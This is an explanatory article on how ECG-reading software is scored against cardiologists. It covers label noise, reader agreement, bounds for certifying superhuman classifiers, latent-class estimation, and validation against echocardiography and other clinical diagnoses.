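While the cardiologists labelled, their software displayed measurements from the University of Glasgow's ECG program, Uni-G, which calculates the heart rate and the durations of waves and intervals. This probably made some labels more accurate, since several of the diagnoses depend on a numerical cut-off. First-degree AV block, for example, requires a PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex) of more than 200 milliseconds, which is tedious to measure by eye.

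However, Uni-G had also helped produce the labels that the network learned from. The researchers accepted a diagnosis for training if both the cardiologist's original report and at least one of Uni-G's two automatic classifications included it. They also used the program's measurements to overrule doctors, for example rejecting 8,376 of their diagnoses of sinus tachycardia because the measured heart rate was below 100.

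An error in the program could therefore enter both the training labels and the test labels. Suppose Uni-G places the start of the P wave too early on faint tracings and reports a PR interval of 210 milliseconds when the true value is 190. Many such tracings are labelled "first-degree AV block" in the training data, and the network learns to give that answer. In the test, both cardiologists see "210" on the screen and mark first-degree AV block. Because they agree, the tracing never reaches the senior specialist. The network's answer is then counted as correct, and a resident who measures 190 by hand is marked wrong. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether this kind of error occurred. The researchers could have checked by having cardiologists who had not seen the measurements relabel some of the tracings.

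There is good evidence that software's suggestions change readers' answers. According to *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs on the accuracy of healthcare*, seeing a computer interpretation raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points among cardiology trainees and by 19.9 among medical students. Those readers gained because the computer was right often enough, but readers may also follow it when it is wrong. They saw a suggested diagnosis, which is a stronger hint than the measurements that the Brazilian cardiologists saw.

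The network's errors point to the same difficulty. Most involved measurements close to a cut-off, such as a heart rate just above 50 beats per minute that the network called sinus bradycardia. In such cases, a difference of one beat can change the label, so two careful readers who measure the rate separately could disagree even though neither has misread the rhythm.

### How far cardiologists agree about atrial fibrillation

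The SAFER readings resemble ordinary screening work more closely than most test sets do. People aged 65 and over recorded 30-second ECGs at home by holding a small device between their thumbs. An algorithm and then a nurse filtered the recordings, and two highly experienced cardiologists reviewed those from 190 of the 2,141 participants. Both cardiologists gave a diagnosis for 1,843 ECGs.

| | Second cardiologist: AF | Second cardiologist: not AF | Second cardiologist: cannot exclude AF |
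|---|---|---|---|
| First cardiologist: AF | 144 | 84 | 7 |
| First cardiologist: not AF | 28 | 1,424 | 37 |
| First cardiologist: cannot exclude AF | 7 | 93 | 19 |

The two cardiologists agreed on 86.1% of the ECGs. Chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, so kappa was 0.51. At least one cardiologist diagnosed AF on 270 ECGs, but both did so on only 144 of them.

The cardiologists also gave each participant an overall diagnosis, with access to all of that person's recordings. One diagnosed AF in 72 people and the other in 50, including 44 people whom both diagnosed with it. For another 31 participants, one cardiologist diagnosed AF and the other ruled it out. These disagreements matter to patients because an AF diagnosis often leads to anticoagulants, which increase the risk of bleeding.

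The cardiologists agreed on 88.0% of the ECGs of adequate quality but on only 63.3% of the poor-quality ones. They also agreed on 80% of the participants who had recorded at least 67 adequate ECGs, but on only 53% of those with fewer.

Hibbitt and colleagues list earlier studies of AF diagnosis from single-lead ECGs, in which kappa ranged from 0.28 to 0.94, with the lowest values in studies outside hospitals. In *Accuracy and variability of cardiologist interpretation of single lead electrocardiograms* (2023), Pipilas, Khurshid and colleagues had 15 cardiologists read recordings from another screening trial, and pairs of them agreed 69% of the time. The Stanford readers agreed at a similar rate, 72.8%, but they were choosing among 12 labels, so the two figures measure different things.

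Agreement appears to be higher on 12-lead ECGs than on single-lead ones. Among hospital patients who had both kinds of recording, kappa for diagnosing supraventricular tachycardia was 0.97 with 12 leads and 0.76 with one. In an earlier British trial, cardiologists agreed on all but seven of 2,592 12-lead tracings (99.7%). Comparing that trial with SAFER is less fair, because 93% of the trial's tracings were normal. Under 1% were normal in SAFER, where the algorithm and the nurse had already removed most of the easy ones.

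Adding a second reader and an adjudicator may recover much of the accuracy lost when cardiologists read a single-lead ECG instead of a 12-lead one. Measured against 12-lead ECGs, the cardiologists in the Pipilas trial had a sensitivity of 77.4% and a specificity of 73.0% for AF. In a different study, two senior cardiologists read single-lead ECGs separately and a third reviewed their disagreements. The resulting labels had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. The patients and devices differed between the studies, so adjudication may explain only part of the gap. The 12-lead diagnosis is also a reading of an ECG, though it is based on more information.

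Readers also disagree about other findings, and not only subtle ones. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians initially gave the same interpretation for 222 of 310 ECGs. Most of the findings they missed concerned the shape of the waves, but on three ECGs at least one physician missed complete AV block. Experience can reduce disagreement. *Inter- and intra-observer variability of visual fragmented QRS scoring* reports a kappa of 0.651 among five readers looking for notches in the QRS complex, a possible sign of scarring, and 0.823 between the two experienced ones.

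### How accurately clinicians read, and how consistently

*Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that tested physicians and medical students on ECGs. Before extra training, the median score was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists. Scores in individual studies ranged from 4% to 95%. After training, the medians were 81% for practising physicians and 88% for cardiologists, according to JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?*, a summary of the review for emergency doctors.

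These percentages depend heavily on the tests. Most had around ten questions, usually written by the researchers for that one study, so a median across them mixes easy tests with hard ones. The correct answers usually came from expert consensus, as JournalFeed points out. A cardiologist's 75% is therefore mostly a rate of agreement with other experts, and some of the other 25% may be the panel's errors. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* used cardiologists as its reference and cites the same 75% as a reason to consider that choice a source of bias.

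Newer results show a similar gradient. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* reports one comparison in which experts scored 93%, third-year residents 84% and first-year residents 73%. In *Predictors of ECG Interpretation Proficiency in Healthcare Professionals*, 1,206 people, including nurses, medical students, residents and cardiology trainees, averaged 56%. Those who read more ECGs each week scored about ten points higher, but clinical experience was not itself significantly associated with the score. Studies that compare software with "physicians" should therefore report how often those physicians read ECGs.

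Cardiologists may also disagree with their own earlier readings. In an older experiment, two cardiologists read 100 hospital ECGs and later re-read 25 of them without seeing their first answers. For heart attacks and enlarged heart chambers, one cardiologist's readings varied by 25% and the other's by 22.7%. When the tracings included the patient's clinical details, the variation fell to 14.7% and 6.7%. Readers who get only the tracing, as in the Stanford study, may therefore be less consistent than they would be at work. Clinical details do not necessarily make readers more accurate, however, because a reader who knows that a patient has chest pain may interpret the same doubtful sign as a heart attack both times.

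### Agreement with one's own consensus

Some datasets report a kappa that does not compare independent readers. *VitalDB Arrhythmia Database* (Eun, Shim and colleagues, 2026) presents labelled ECGs from 482 patients undergoing surgery. Software picked out candidate stretches of recording, and at least two of five anesthesiologists labelled each stretch independently. The full group then met to resolve disagreements in 45 of the 482 cases (9.3%). The abstract reports "excellent agreement", with an overall kappa of 0.930.

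That kappa compares the anesthesiologists' initial labels with the final consensus, which the same people formed. When two readers initially agreed, their shared label normally became the consensus, so both automatically matched it. When they disagreed, the consensus usually had to be one of their two labels, so one reader still matched it.

Suppose two readers disagree on 20% of recordings in a yes-or-no task where half the answers are yes. Their kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. They then discuss the disputed recordings and accept each reader's label for half of them. Each reader's first labels match the consensus on 90% of recordings, which gives a kappa of 0.80. Comparing each reader with the consensus rather than with the other reader halves the measured disagreement, even though the readers are no more consistent. If the same halving applied to VitalDB, a kappa of 0.930 against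 the consensus would correspond to about 0.86 between two readers. This conversion is rough because the real discussions may not have split evenly.

A kappa of 0.86 would still be high, but it would measure agreement only on the stretches the software had selected and would not show whether the software had overlooked any arrhythmias.

The same effect can raise cardiologists' scores when they are compared with software. *CODE-II* (2025) introduces a successor to the Brazilian dataset, with a test set in which all reviewers fully agreed on 74.4% of the ECGs. Scored against the final labels, the cardiologists who had read the most ECGs averaged an F1 of 0.966. The paper notes that the labels came from agreement among these cardiologists, which helps explain the high scores. Software that scored 0.95 on the same test would appear slightly worse than the cardiologists, although their readings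 helped set the labels and the software's did not. Hannun and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each cardiologist only on recordings that other cardiologists had labelled. Dataset builders can avoid it by publishing the agreement between the first, independent readings, as Ribeiro and colleagues did.

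## When a higher score than cardiologists shows higher accuracy

The people who write the reference labels will get some of them wrong. Software can therefore score higher than a cardiologist either because it reads ECGs more accurately or because it repeats more of the labelers' mistakes. The scores alone don't show which, so a claim that the software is more accurate needs other evidence.

### How the panel's mistakes enter the score

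Suppose a panel of cardiologists writes the reference labels for 1,000 recordings, marking each one as showing AF or not, and gets 900 right. Two hypothetical programs then read the same recordings. Program A is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the panel's. Program B imitates the panel, giving the panel's answer on 97% of the recordings and the opposite answer on a random 3%.

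| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Program right, panel right | 855 | 873 |
| Program right, panel wrong | 95 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 97 |
| Program wrong, panel right | 45 | 27 |
| Matches the panel's label | 860 (86%) | 970 (97%) |
| Matches the patient's true condition | 950 (95%) | 876 (87.6%) |

Program B scores 11 points higher than program A but is 7.4 points less accurate. It is also less accurate than the panel it imitates. A cardiologist who is right 92% of the time, with errors independent of the panel's, would score 83.6% on this test, so a study could truthfully report that program B "outperformed" that cardiologist by 13 points. Even a flawless program would score only 90%, because it would be marked wrong whenever the panel was wrong.

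The table follows a simple rule, which holds for any number of possible labels:

score = accuracy + panel mistakes that the reader repeats − panel mistakes that the reader gets right

All four terms are shares of the whole set of recordings. This gives 95% + 0.5% − 9.5% = 86% for program A and 87.6% + 9.7% − 0.3% = 97% for program B.

If every reader's errors are independent of the panel's, the last two terms shrink the gap between readers' scores, but the more accurate reader still always scores higher. The score on this yes-or-no test is then 10% plus 0.8 times the accuracy. The assumption of independence fails when one reader repeats more of the panel's mistakes than another does.

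Even a small share of wrong reference labels can give a network a higher score than equally accurate cardiologists. *Revolutionizing electrocardiography* describes a network that scored 90% on 12-lead ECGs, while cardiologists scored 83% on the same ECGs. Suppose that 7% of the reference labels in such a comparison are wrong. If the network repeats the wrong label on 5% of the recordings and gives the true one on 1%, its accuracy is 86% (90 − 5 + 1). If the cardiologists repeat the wrong label on 2% and give the true one on 5%, their accuracy is also 86% (83 − 2 + 5), and the wrong labels account for the network's whole seven-point lead.

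The problem is worse for rare rhythms, because a few wrong labels can make up a large share of the positive ones. If 50 of 1,000 recordings show VT, and the panel finds 45 of them but wrongly marks VT on 19 others, 97.6% of its labels are right. A flawless program would report all 50 true cases, but only 45 of those would match the panel's 64 VT labels, so its apparent sensitivity would be 70% and its F1 score 0.79.

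Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, since faint P waves and noisy signals are hard for every reader to interpret. In the Stanford study, the comparison readers belonged to the same group of nine cardiologists as the committees, so they probably repeated some of the committees' mistakes, which would have raised their scores. The network was trained on technicians' labels and could have repeated more or fewer of those mistakes than the readers did. Nobody has measured how many of the committees' mistakes the readers or the network repeated.

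### Whether a network can surpass the people who taught it

Some researchers reject such superiority claims on principle. Sau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) write in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* that networks trained on human readings "can only ever be as good as expert human interpretation". They trained their own network on diagnoses from catheter studies instead.

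The objection holds for some errors but not others. Suppose technicians carelessly label 20% of thousands of similar AF recordings as sinus rhythm. Training moves the network's AF score for such recordings towards 0.8, the share labelled AF. At a threshold of 0.5, the network then correctly reports AF on nearly all of them, compared with 80% for the technicians.

Now imagine a type of AF with wide QRS complexes that 60% of the technicians mistake for VT. The network's VT score for these recordings settles near 0.6, so it reports VT on all of them. The technicians were wrong 60% of the time, and the network is wrong every time. Training thus works much like a majority vote, which removes scattered errors and entrenches common ones. (Both examples assume that the network treats similar recordings alike. A network that memorised its training examples one by one would reproduce the careless errors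 too.)

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published *Man versus model of man*, a study of models that predict what an expert will say. According to *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023), such a model can be more accurate on new cases than the experts it mimics, even without being trained on the true answers. The usual explanation is that a formula weighs the same evidence the same way every time, while an expert's judgement varies with fatigue, mood and attention.

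Hannun and colleagues randomly assigned each recording in the Stanford training data to a technician, so one technician's mistakes were spread across the rhythms and could average out. But any mistake that came from the technicians' shared annotation rules would have appeared throughout the labels, and more data labeled under the same rules would not have removed it.

The researchers also scored the network on 8,761 recordings that technicians had labelled, and its scores were slightly higher there than against the committees' labels. The network could have scored higher because it had learned the technicians' labelling habits, or because the researchers had used the same recordings to tune it.

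So neither human labels nor the rate at which the labellers agree caps a network's accuracy, though Xu and colleagues note that many researchers have assumed, without proof, that the agreement rate does. But without true labels, it is hard to tell whether a particular network is more accurate than the people who labelled its training data.

### A ceiling for the readers and a floor for the software

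Xu and colleagues propose a way to use human labels alone to show that software is more accurate than the average human reader. They calculate the highest accuracy the average reader could have, given how often the readers disagree, and the lowest accuracy the software could have, given how often it matches the reference labels. If the software's lowest possible accuracy is above the average reader's highest, the software is more accurate.

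For the ceiling, consider two readers. They agree whenever both are right, and sometimes also when both make the same mistake, so their rate of agreement is at least as high as the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues then assume that readers' successes are positively correlated: if one reader gets a recording right, another is at least as likely as usual to get it right too. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies:

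agreement ≥ probability that both are right ≥ accuracy of reader 1 × accuracy of reader 2

With K readers, there are K² such pairs if each reader also counts as a pair with himself or herself. Averaging the right-hand side over all of them gives the square of the readers' average accuracy. On the left, the K self-pairs agree 100% of the time, and the others agree at some average rate r. Taking the square root gives the strict ceiling:

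average accuracy ≤ √[(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K]

The self-pairs make this ceiling loose when there are few readers, so Xu and colleagues also use an approximate ceiling, √r, which excludes self-pairs. The two ceilings converge as the number of readers grows, but √r can be too low if the readers differ in skill. For example, if one reader is always right on a yes-or-no question and the other is right half the time, they agree on 50% of the recordings. The approximate ceiling is then √0.5, or about 71%, which is below their average accuracy of 75%.

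The floor depends on what the software does when the reference label is wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that, in those cases, the software is still at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. It then gets at least as many of the panel's mistakes right as it repeats, and by the rule for scores above, its accuracy is at least as high as its score:

accuracy of the software ≥ share of recordings on which it matches the reference label

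Program A satisfies this assumption, so its score of 86% is a valid lower bound on its accuracy, which is 95%. Program B violates the assumption because it gives the wrong answer 97% of the time when the panel is wrong. Its score of 97% is therefore far above its true accuracy, and the method would certify it as superior to many readers who are more accurate.

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on invented tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images of coloured objects and 100 of shapes, then asked ten online workers which colour or shape was most common in each. Workers were right 83.6% of the time on colour images, and 85.0% of the time when another worker was also right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. When the workers' combined answer was wrong on a shape image, a weak model gave the correct answer 57.9% of the time and a strong model 89.5%.

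The assumptions held, but the test was easy in one respect. The researchers had trained the models on generated images, whose labels presumably came from the computer and not from people, so the models could not have learned the workers' mistakes. Learning such mistakes is the main danger with a network trained on human readings.

The researchers then applied the method to language models. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 10,000 test items and five human labels for each. The approximate ceiling for the average person was 87.9%, the strict ceiling was 90.4%, and the best model matched the reference labels 91.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues calculated a confidence above 99.9% that the model surpassed the average person. On a test of whether 1,821 film reviews were positive or negative, the best model also scored above both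 ceilings, but the confidence was only 62% because the margin was small and the test set smaller.

Those models had learned from human labels, so shared mistakes could have inflated the lower bounds on their accuracy. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found errors in the reference answers of other popular language benchmarks. They also point out that a system can use accidental patterns common to the training and test items to give the expected answer without good evidence for it. People taking the test don't have access to those patterns. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels, where possible, to check the assumptions.

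### The bounds applied to the Stanford network

Pairs of Stanford cardiologists gave the same label 72.8% of the time. The average cardiologist's accuracy can therefore be at most √0.728, or about 85%, by the approximate formula. The strict ceiling for six readers per recording is √[(1 + 5 × 0.728) / 6], or about 88%.

The floor for the network is its rate of agreement with the committees, which the 2019 paper does not give. The closest figure is the network's interval-by-interval F1 of 0.807, an imperfect substitute because F1 also depends on how false positives are spread across the labels. For the earlier network, the preprint by Rajpurkar and colleagues gives a better figure, the average sensitivity across rhythms, weighted by how common each rhythm is. This average equals the share of all intervals on which the network and the committee agree. It was 78.4% for the network and 72.4% for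 the cardiologists, although the preprint used 14 labels and the 2019 paper used 12.

Neither 0.784 nor 0.807 reaches 0.85, so the method does not show that the network was more accurate than the cardiologists, but this isn't evidence that it was less accurate. The cardiologists' agreement with the committees sets a lower bound on their accuracy too. With the 2019 F1 scores as stand-ins, the method places the average cardiologist's accuracy between about 75% and 88% and the network's between about 81% and 100%. These ranges overlap, but the network is more accurate in most combinations of values within them.

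The network also had almost no chance of passing. Rates measured on a limited number of recordings can differ from the true ones by luck, so the method requires a margin. For N recordings, the probability that a measured rate is off by more than t in a given direction is at most exp(−2Nt²). With 328 recordings and a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each bound, t is 0.075. To be certified with 95% confidence, the network would have had to match the committees about 97% of the time against the approximate ceiling, and more than 99% against the strict one. Even a flawless network matches a committee only when the committee is right, so the committees' labels would have had to be at least that accurate.

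A passing result would still have had two weaknesses. Xu and colleagues prefer more readers than possible labels, but the Stanford study had six readers and 12 labels. The floor would also have depended on the network not repeating the committees' mistakes, which nobody could check without more reliable labels.

### How disagreement among experts compresses the scores

The cardiologists' low scores may be due more to the recordings than to their skill. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) relate an expert's expected accuracy against the majority label to the share of experts who chose that label. If three out of five radiologists see an enlarged heart on an X-ray, another radiologist with similar training has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. Over many such X-rays, that radiologist's expected accuracy against the majority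 label is therefore also about 60%.

The theory also predicts F1 scores. Let p be the probability of giving the majority label and m the share of items on which that label is positive. The expected share of true positives is m × p. False negatives make up m × (1 − p) and false positives (1 − m) × (1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

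An expert who gives the majority label 90% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.90 if 50% of the items are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are.

Elangovan and colleagues checked these predictions on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently. Three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models labelled the same X-rays, and the researchers scored each one against the majority label from the first five. The table gives F1 scores for three findings, grouped by how many of the five agreed.

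| Finding | Reader | 3 of 5 agreed | 4 of 5 agreed | All 5 agreed | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Radiologists | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| | Gemini 3 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Lung opacity | Radiologists | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| | Gemini 3 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Support devices | Radiologists | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
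| | Gemini 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Both models slightly outscored the radiologists at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, on the most disputed X-rays, but the radiologists led by 22 points on the undisputed ones. Across all the findings tested, the radiologists' average accuracy was 63% on the most disputed X-rays, where the theory predicts 60%, and 95% on the undisputed ones.

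For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3's F1 score came within two points of the radiologists' overall but trailed by 35 points on the X-rays where all five had agreed. The 35-point gap overstates the difference. The five had found an enlarged heart on only about six of those 162 X-rays, so a few errors can halve the F1. The radiologists' accuracy was 98%, compared with Gemini 3's 91%.

The study's analysis of about 200,000 mammograms is weaker because it had no additional doctor to score. It instead drew the "human" answers at random from the same readings that formed the reference labels. Where both doctors had agreed, the simulated human was bound to score 100%.

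When even experts score poorly, Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. They treat an adjudicator's ruling as one more opinion, which does not make a disputed label certain. The same reasoning applies to the senior specialist who settled disagreements in the Brazilian ECG study.

The Stanford researchers had six individual readings of every recording and could have divided their scores in this way. To avoid circularity, they would have had to sort each cardiologist's recordings by how far the other five agreed. A network that outscored the cardiologists only on disputed recordings would deserve more suspicion than one that also outscored them where they agreed. Still, an agreement rate of 72.8% is far above what guessing among 12 labels would produce, so the test could certainly distinguish an expert from a random labeller.

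Scoring disputed and undisputed recordings separately helps to expose weak software, but it is less suited to proving that software is better than human readers. Human readers already score close to 100% on undisputed recordings, which leaves a better program little room to score higher. There is more room on disputed recordings, but their labels are the least reliable, and even a label that all five experts agree on can be wrong.

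The theory also allows software to score higher than the experts themselves, although Elangovan and colleagues sometimes write as if it did not. A network that averages out individual experts' quirks can predict the majority answer more often than any single expert gives it. The researchers cite an earlier study in which models reached an F1 of 67% and humans 57%. Such a lead shows that the software predicts the experts' majority vote well, which is the same as accuracy only when the majority is right.

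### Estimating accuracy when no true label exists

A researcher can treat the true condition as unknown, rather than assume the panel is correct, and estimate it together with everyone's error rates. Statisticians call this latent-class analysis. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an influential version that gives each reader a separate table of error rates, such as how often that reader calls AF when it is present and when it is absent.

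The calculation starts with a rough guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and works out each reader's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every recording, giving more weight to readers who appear more reliable. It repeats both steps, using the new probabilities to update the error rates, until the numbers stop changing.

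A reliable reader can then outweigh two unreliable ones. Suppose half the recordings show AF, and one reader is right 95% of the time and two others 70% of the time, whether or not AF is present. The reliable reader reports AF on a recording and the others do not. The probability of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 if AF is present and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if it is absent. The probability that the recording shows AF is therefore 0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.0245), or 78%, although a majority vote would label it "no AF".

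This calculation can include the software as one more reader, without assuming that the panel is better. But the basic method assumes that readers' errors are independent once the true condition is known. If two readers make the same mistake, their agreement is counted as evidence that both are right. With three readers and a yes-or-no question, there is just enough data to estimate the error rates, but not enough to test this assumption as well.

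We can make a crude estimate by hand from the published Stanford figures if we assume that all errors are independent and that two readers who are both wrong never pick the same wrong label. Two cardiologists then agree only when both are right, so the average cardiologist's accuracy is √0.728, or 85%. If we again treat the F1 scores as rates of agreement, the committees' accuracy is 0.753 / 0.853, or 88%, and the network's is 0.807 / 0.883, or 91%. On these assumptions, the network was more accurate than both the average cardiologist and the committees.

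Under different assumptions, the same published match rates would make the average cardiologist more accurate than the network. If the committees were right on 85% of the intervals and the network repeated their wrong label on 10% of all intervals, the network's match rate of 80.7% would include only 70.7% on which it was right. It could also have been right on the other 5% on which the committees were wrong, so its accuracy would be at most 75.7%. If the average cardiologist, whose match rate was 75.3%, repeated the committees' mistakes on 3% of the intervals and gave the true label on another 6% that the committees got wrong, that cardiologist's accuracy would be 75.3 − 3 + 6 = 78.3%.

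The independent-errors explanation has simpler arithmetic, but the network and the cardiologists make similar confusions, which is evidence against it. The other explanation requires the network to repeat two-thirds of the committees' mistakes, which is a lot for a network that never saw their labels. The truth could easily lie between the two. Without independent evidence about shared errors, the results of a more complex latent-class model would mostly reflect the researcher's assumptions.

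### Testing whether software can replace a reader

It may be enough for a developer to show that replacing one of several readers with the software makes no difference, rather than that the software is more accurate. The statistician Nancy Obuchowski developed tests of this kind for medical imaging. They compare how often two human readers agree with each other and how often a human reader agrees with the new method. The method is interchangeable with a reader if the second rate is no more than a preset margin below the first.

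*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a related procedure for large language models that label data. It needs at least three human readers and between 50 and 100 items. The researcher excludes one reader and, for each item, counts how many of the remaining readers agree with the model and how many agree with the excluded reader. Whichever matches more readers gets a point, and both get one for a tie. The researcher repeats this for every reader. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

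To count as better, the model only has to beat the absent reader's score minus a discount, which is applied because software is cheaper than people. If the model scores 85%, the reader scores 90%, and the discount is ten percentage points, the model wins by 85% to 80%. A statistical test then checks that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined. The discount makes sense for labelling film reviews, but in a hospital someone would have to justify accepting worse readings of patients' ECGs because they cost less.

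This procedure works best when the same people have read every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement, so it would suit the Stanford study, which had changing groups of comparison readers. The test repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. On real data, language models passed in about half of the setups.

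These tests would avoid comparing individual ECG readers with a committee that had the advantage of discussion, but they would still measure agreement. Suppose several cardiologists make the same mistakes on 10% of recordings and are right on the rest. A program that copied them, mistakes included, would pass easily. A flawless program would match them on only 90% of recordings, while they would always match one another, so it would fail unless the margin was wide. Calderon and colleagues assume that no true labels are available, so their test cannot distinguish a program worse than the readers from one that is better.

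### Why re-judging only the disagreements inflates the score

Researchers who suspect the reference labels are wrong often ask experts to re-read the recordings on which the software and the panel disagree. This takes less work than re-reading every recording and appears to target the doubtful cases. Hannun and colleagues did something similar when they reviewed the network's apparent false alarms for VT.

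The review can only raise the software's score, because every recording under review already counts as a software error. An error becomes a success if the reviewers side with the software, and nothing changes if they side with the panel. Nobody reviews the recordings on which the software and the panel made the same mistake, so those still count as successes.

Programs A and B from the start of this section show how large the effect can be. Program A's labels differ from the panel's on 140 recordings, and program B's differ on 30.

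| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 87.6% |
| Original score | 86% | 97% |
| Score after flawless reviewers settle the disagreements | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Score after a coin toss settles the disagreements | 93% | 98.5% |

If the reviewers make no mistakes, program A's score comes close to its true accuracy, because program A shares few mistakes with the panel. Program B's score is still almost ten points above its true accuracy and higher than program A's. Reviewers who decide by coin toss raise program A's score by seven points, although their decisions add no information.

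Reviewers need to examine every cardiologist's disagreements with the panel as well as the software's, because a cardiologist who disagreed may also have been right. A review that selects recordings by the software's errors would include such a case only by chance.

Reviewers should also re-read a random sample of the recordings on which the software and the panel agreed, without knowing who gave which label. For program B, about 10% of the agreed labels would turn out to be wrong. The researchers could then estimate the number of shared mistakes in the whole set and correct the score. This works only if the reviewers can recognise the mistakes. If the tracing misleads them as it misled the panel, they will confirm the wrong label, and the researchers will need a diagnosis that does not come from reading the ECG.

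## Testing against diagnoses made without the ECG

For some conditions, doctors can reach a diagnosis without reading the ECG. An ultrasound scan shows a thickened heart wall, and an X-ray taken while dye flows through the coronary arteries shows a blockage. If researchers score both software and cardiologists against these diagnoses, the software no longer gets credit for repeating mistakes that cardiologists often make on ECGs.

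### The CSE study

The best-known early test of this kind came from Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography (CSE), a European Community project started in 1984. *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on ECGs from 1,220 people. Of these, 382 were controls, and the rest had had a heart attack (myocardial infarction), had thickened ventricles (hypertrophy), or both. The diagnoses were based on clinical evidence other than the ECG, and a board of three cardiologists checked that evidence for every case.

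| Measure | Programs, median | Cardiologists, median |
|---|---|---|
| Controls correctly classified as normal | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Sensitivity, left ventricular hypertrophy | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Sensitivity, right ventricular hypertrophy | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Sensitivity, anterior infarction (front wall) | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Sensitivity, inferior infarction (lower wall) | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| Total accuracy | 69.7% | 76.3% |

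The cardiologists missed more than half of the cases of right ventricular hypertrophy, but they did not necessarily misread those tracings. A thickened wall may barely change the ECG, and then even a perfect reader would miss it. A score against a diagnosis made without the ECG therefore reflects both the reader's skill and the information in the recording. Comparing the programs with the cardiologists is still fair, because both had the same tracings and, beyond those, only the patient's age and sex.

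The programs' accuracy differed by method. According to Corabian, seven of the nine applied rules of the kind cardiologists use, and their median accuracy was 69.3%. The other two, from Hannover and Leuven, used statistical classification and had a median of 76.6%, about the same as the cardiologists' 76.3%. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, notes that the study design may have favoured the statistical programs, possibly because they can account for how common each diagnosis is, which helps when the test has a fixed list of seven categories. The cardiologists may have had a similar advantage, since they knew the composition of the database.

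*Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation* (Kors, 1992) reports that the CSE team also scored the programs against the cardiologists' combined readings. This could well have changed the ranking, because programs built on cardiologists' rules should match cardiologists more closely than statistical programs fitted to clinical diagnoses. Summaries of the project report the statistical programs' lead only against the clinical diagnoses, so they do not show whether the ranking changed. Either way, no program could have beaten the combined cardiologists on this measure, because they would have scored 100% against their own readings.

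The team found that the pooled programs and the pooled cardiologists agreed on 87.5% of the cases, but the typical cardiologist was right on only 76.3%. Unless pooling raised the cardiologists' accuracy by more than 11 points, the two groups agreed on some wrong diagnoses. A study with only committee labels cannot detect such shared errors.

Corabian points out that the study's investigators did not select patients at random, included mostly patients with a single disease, and excluded poor-quality tracings and major conduction defects. The study also did not evaluate the programs' rhythm diagnoses, so it provides little evidence about the arrhythmia labels in the Stanford study.

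### Structural heart disease and ultrasound

More recent networks learn directly from the results of other tests. EchoNext, from NewYork-Presbyterian hospital and Columbia University, looks for structural heart disease, which includes leaking or narrowed valves, weak ventricles and thickened walls. Doctors normally diagnose these conditions with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. EchoNext estimates from an ECG whether a scan would find any of them.

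Its developers published their results in Nature in July 2025. They trained the network on more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and scans from 230,000 patients, according to NewYork-Presbyterian. The network's inputs are the ECG tracing, the patient's age and sex, and five standard ECG measurements.

Thirteen cardiologists then produced 3,200 readings, half of them with EchoNext's help. EchoNext scored 77%, and the cardiologists scored 64% alone and 69% with its help. The hospital describes these figures as the share of structural heart problems identified. Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) describes the cardiologists' 64% as accuracy, which would also count healthy patients correctly cleared. The difference matters because a reader can raise the share of problems found just by flagging more people.

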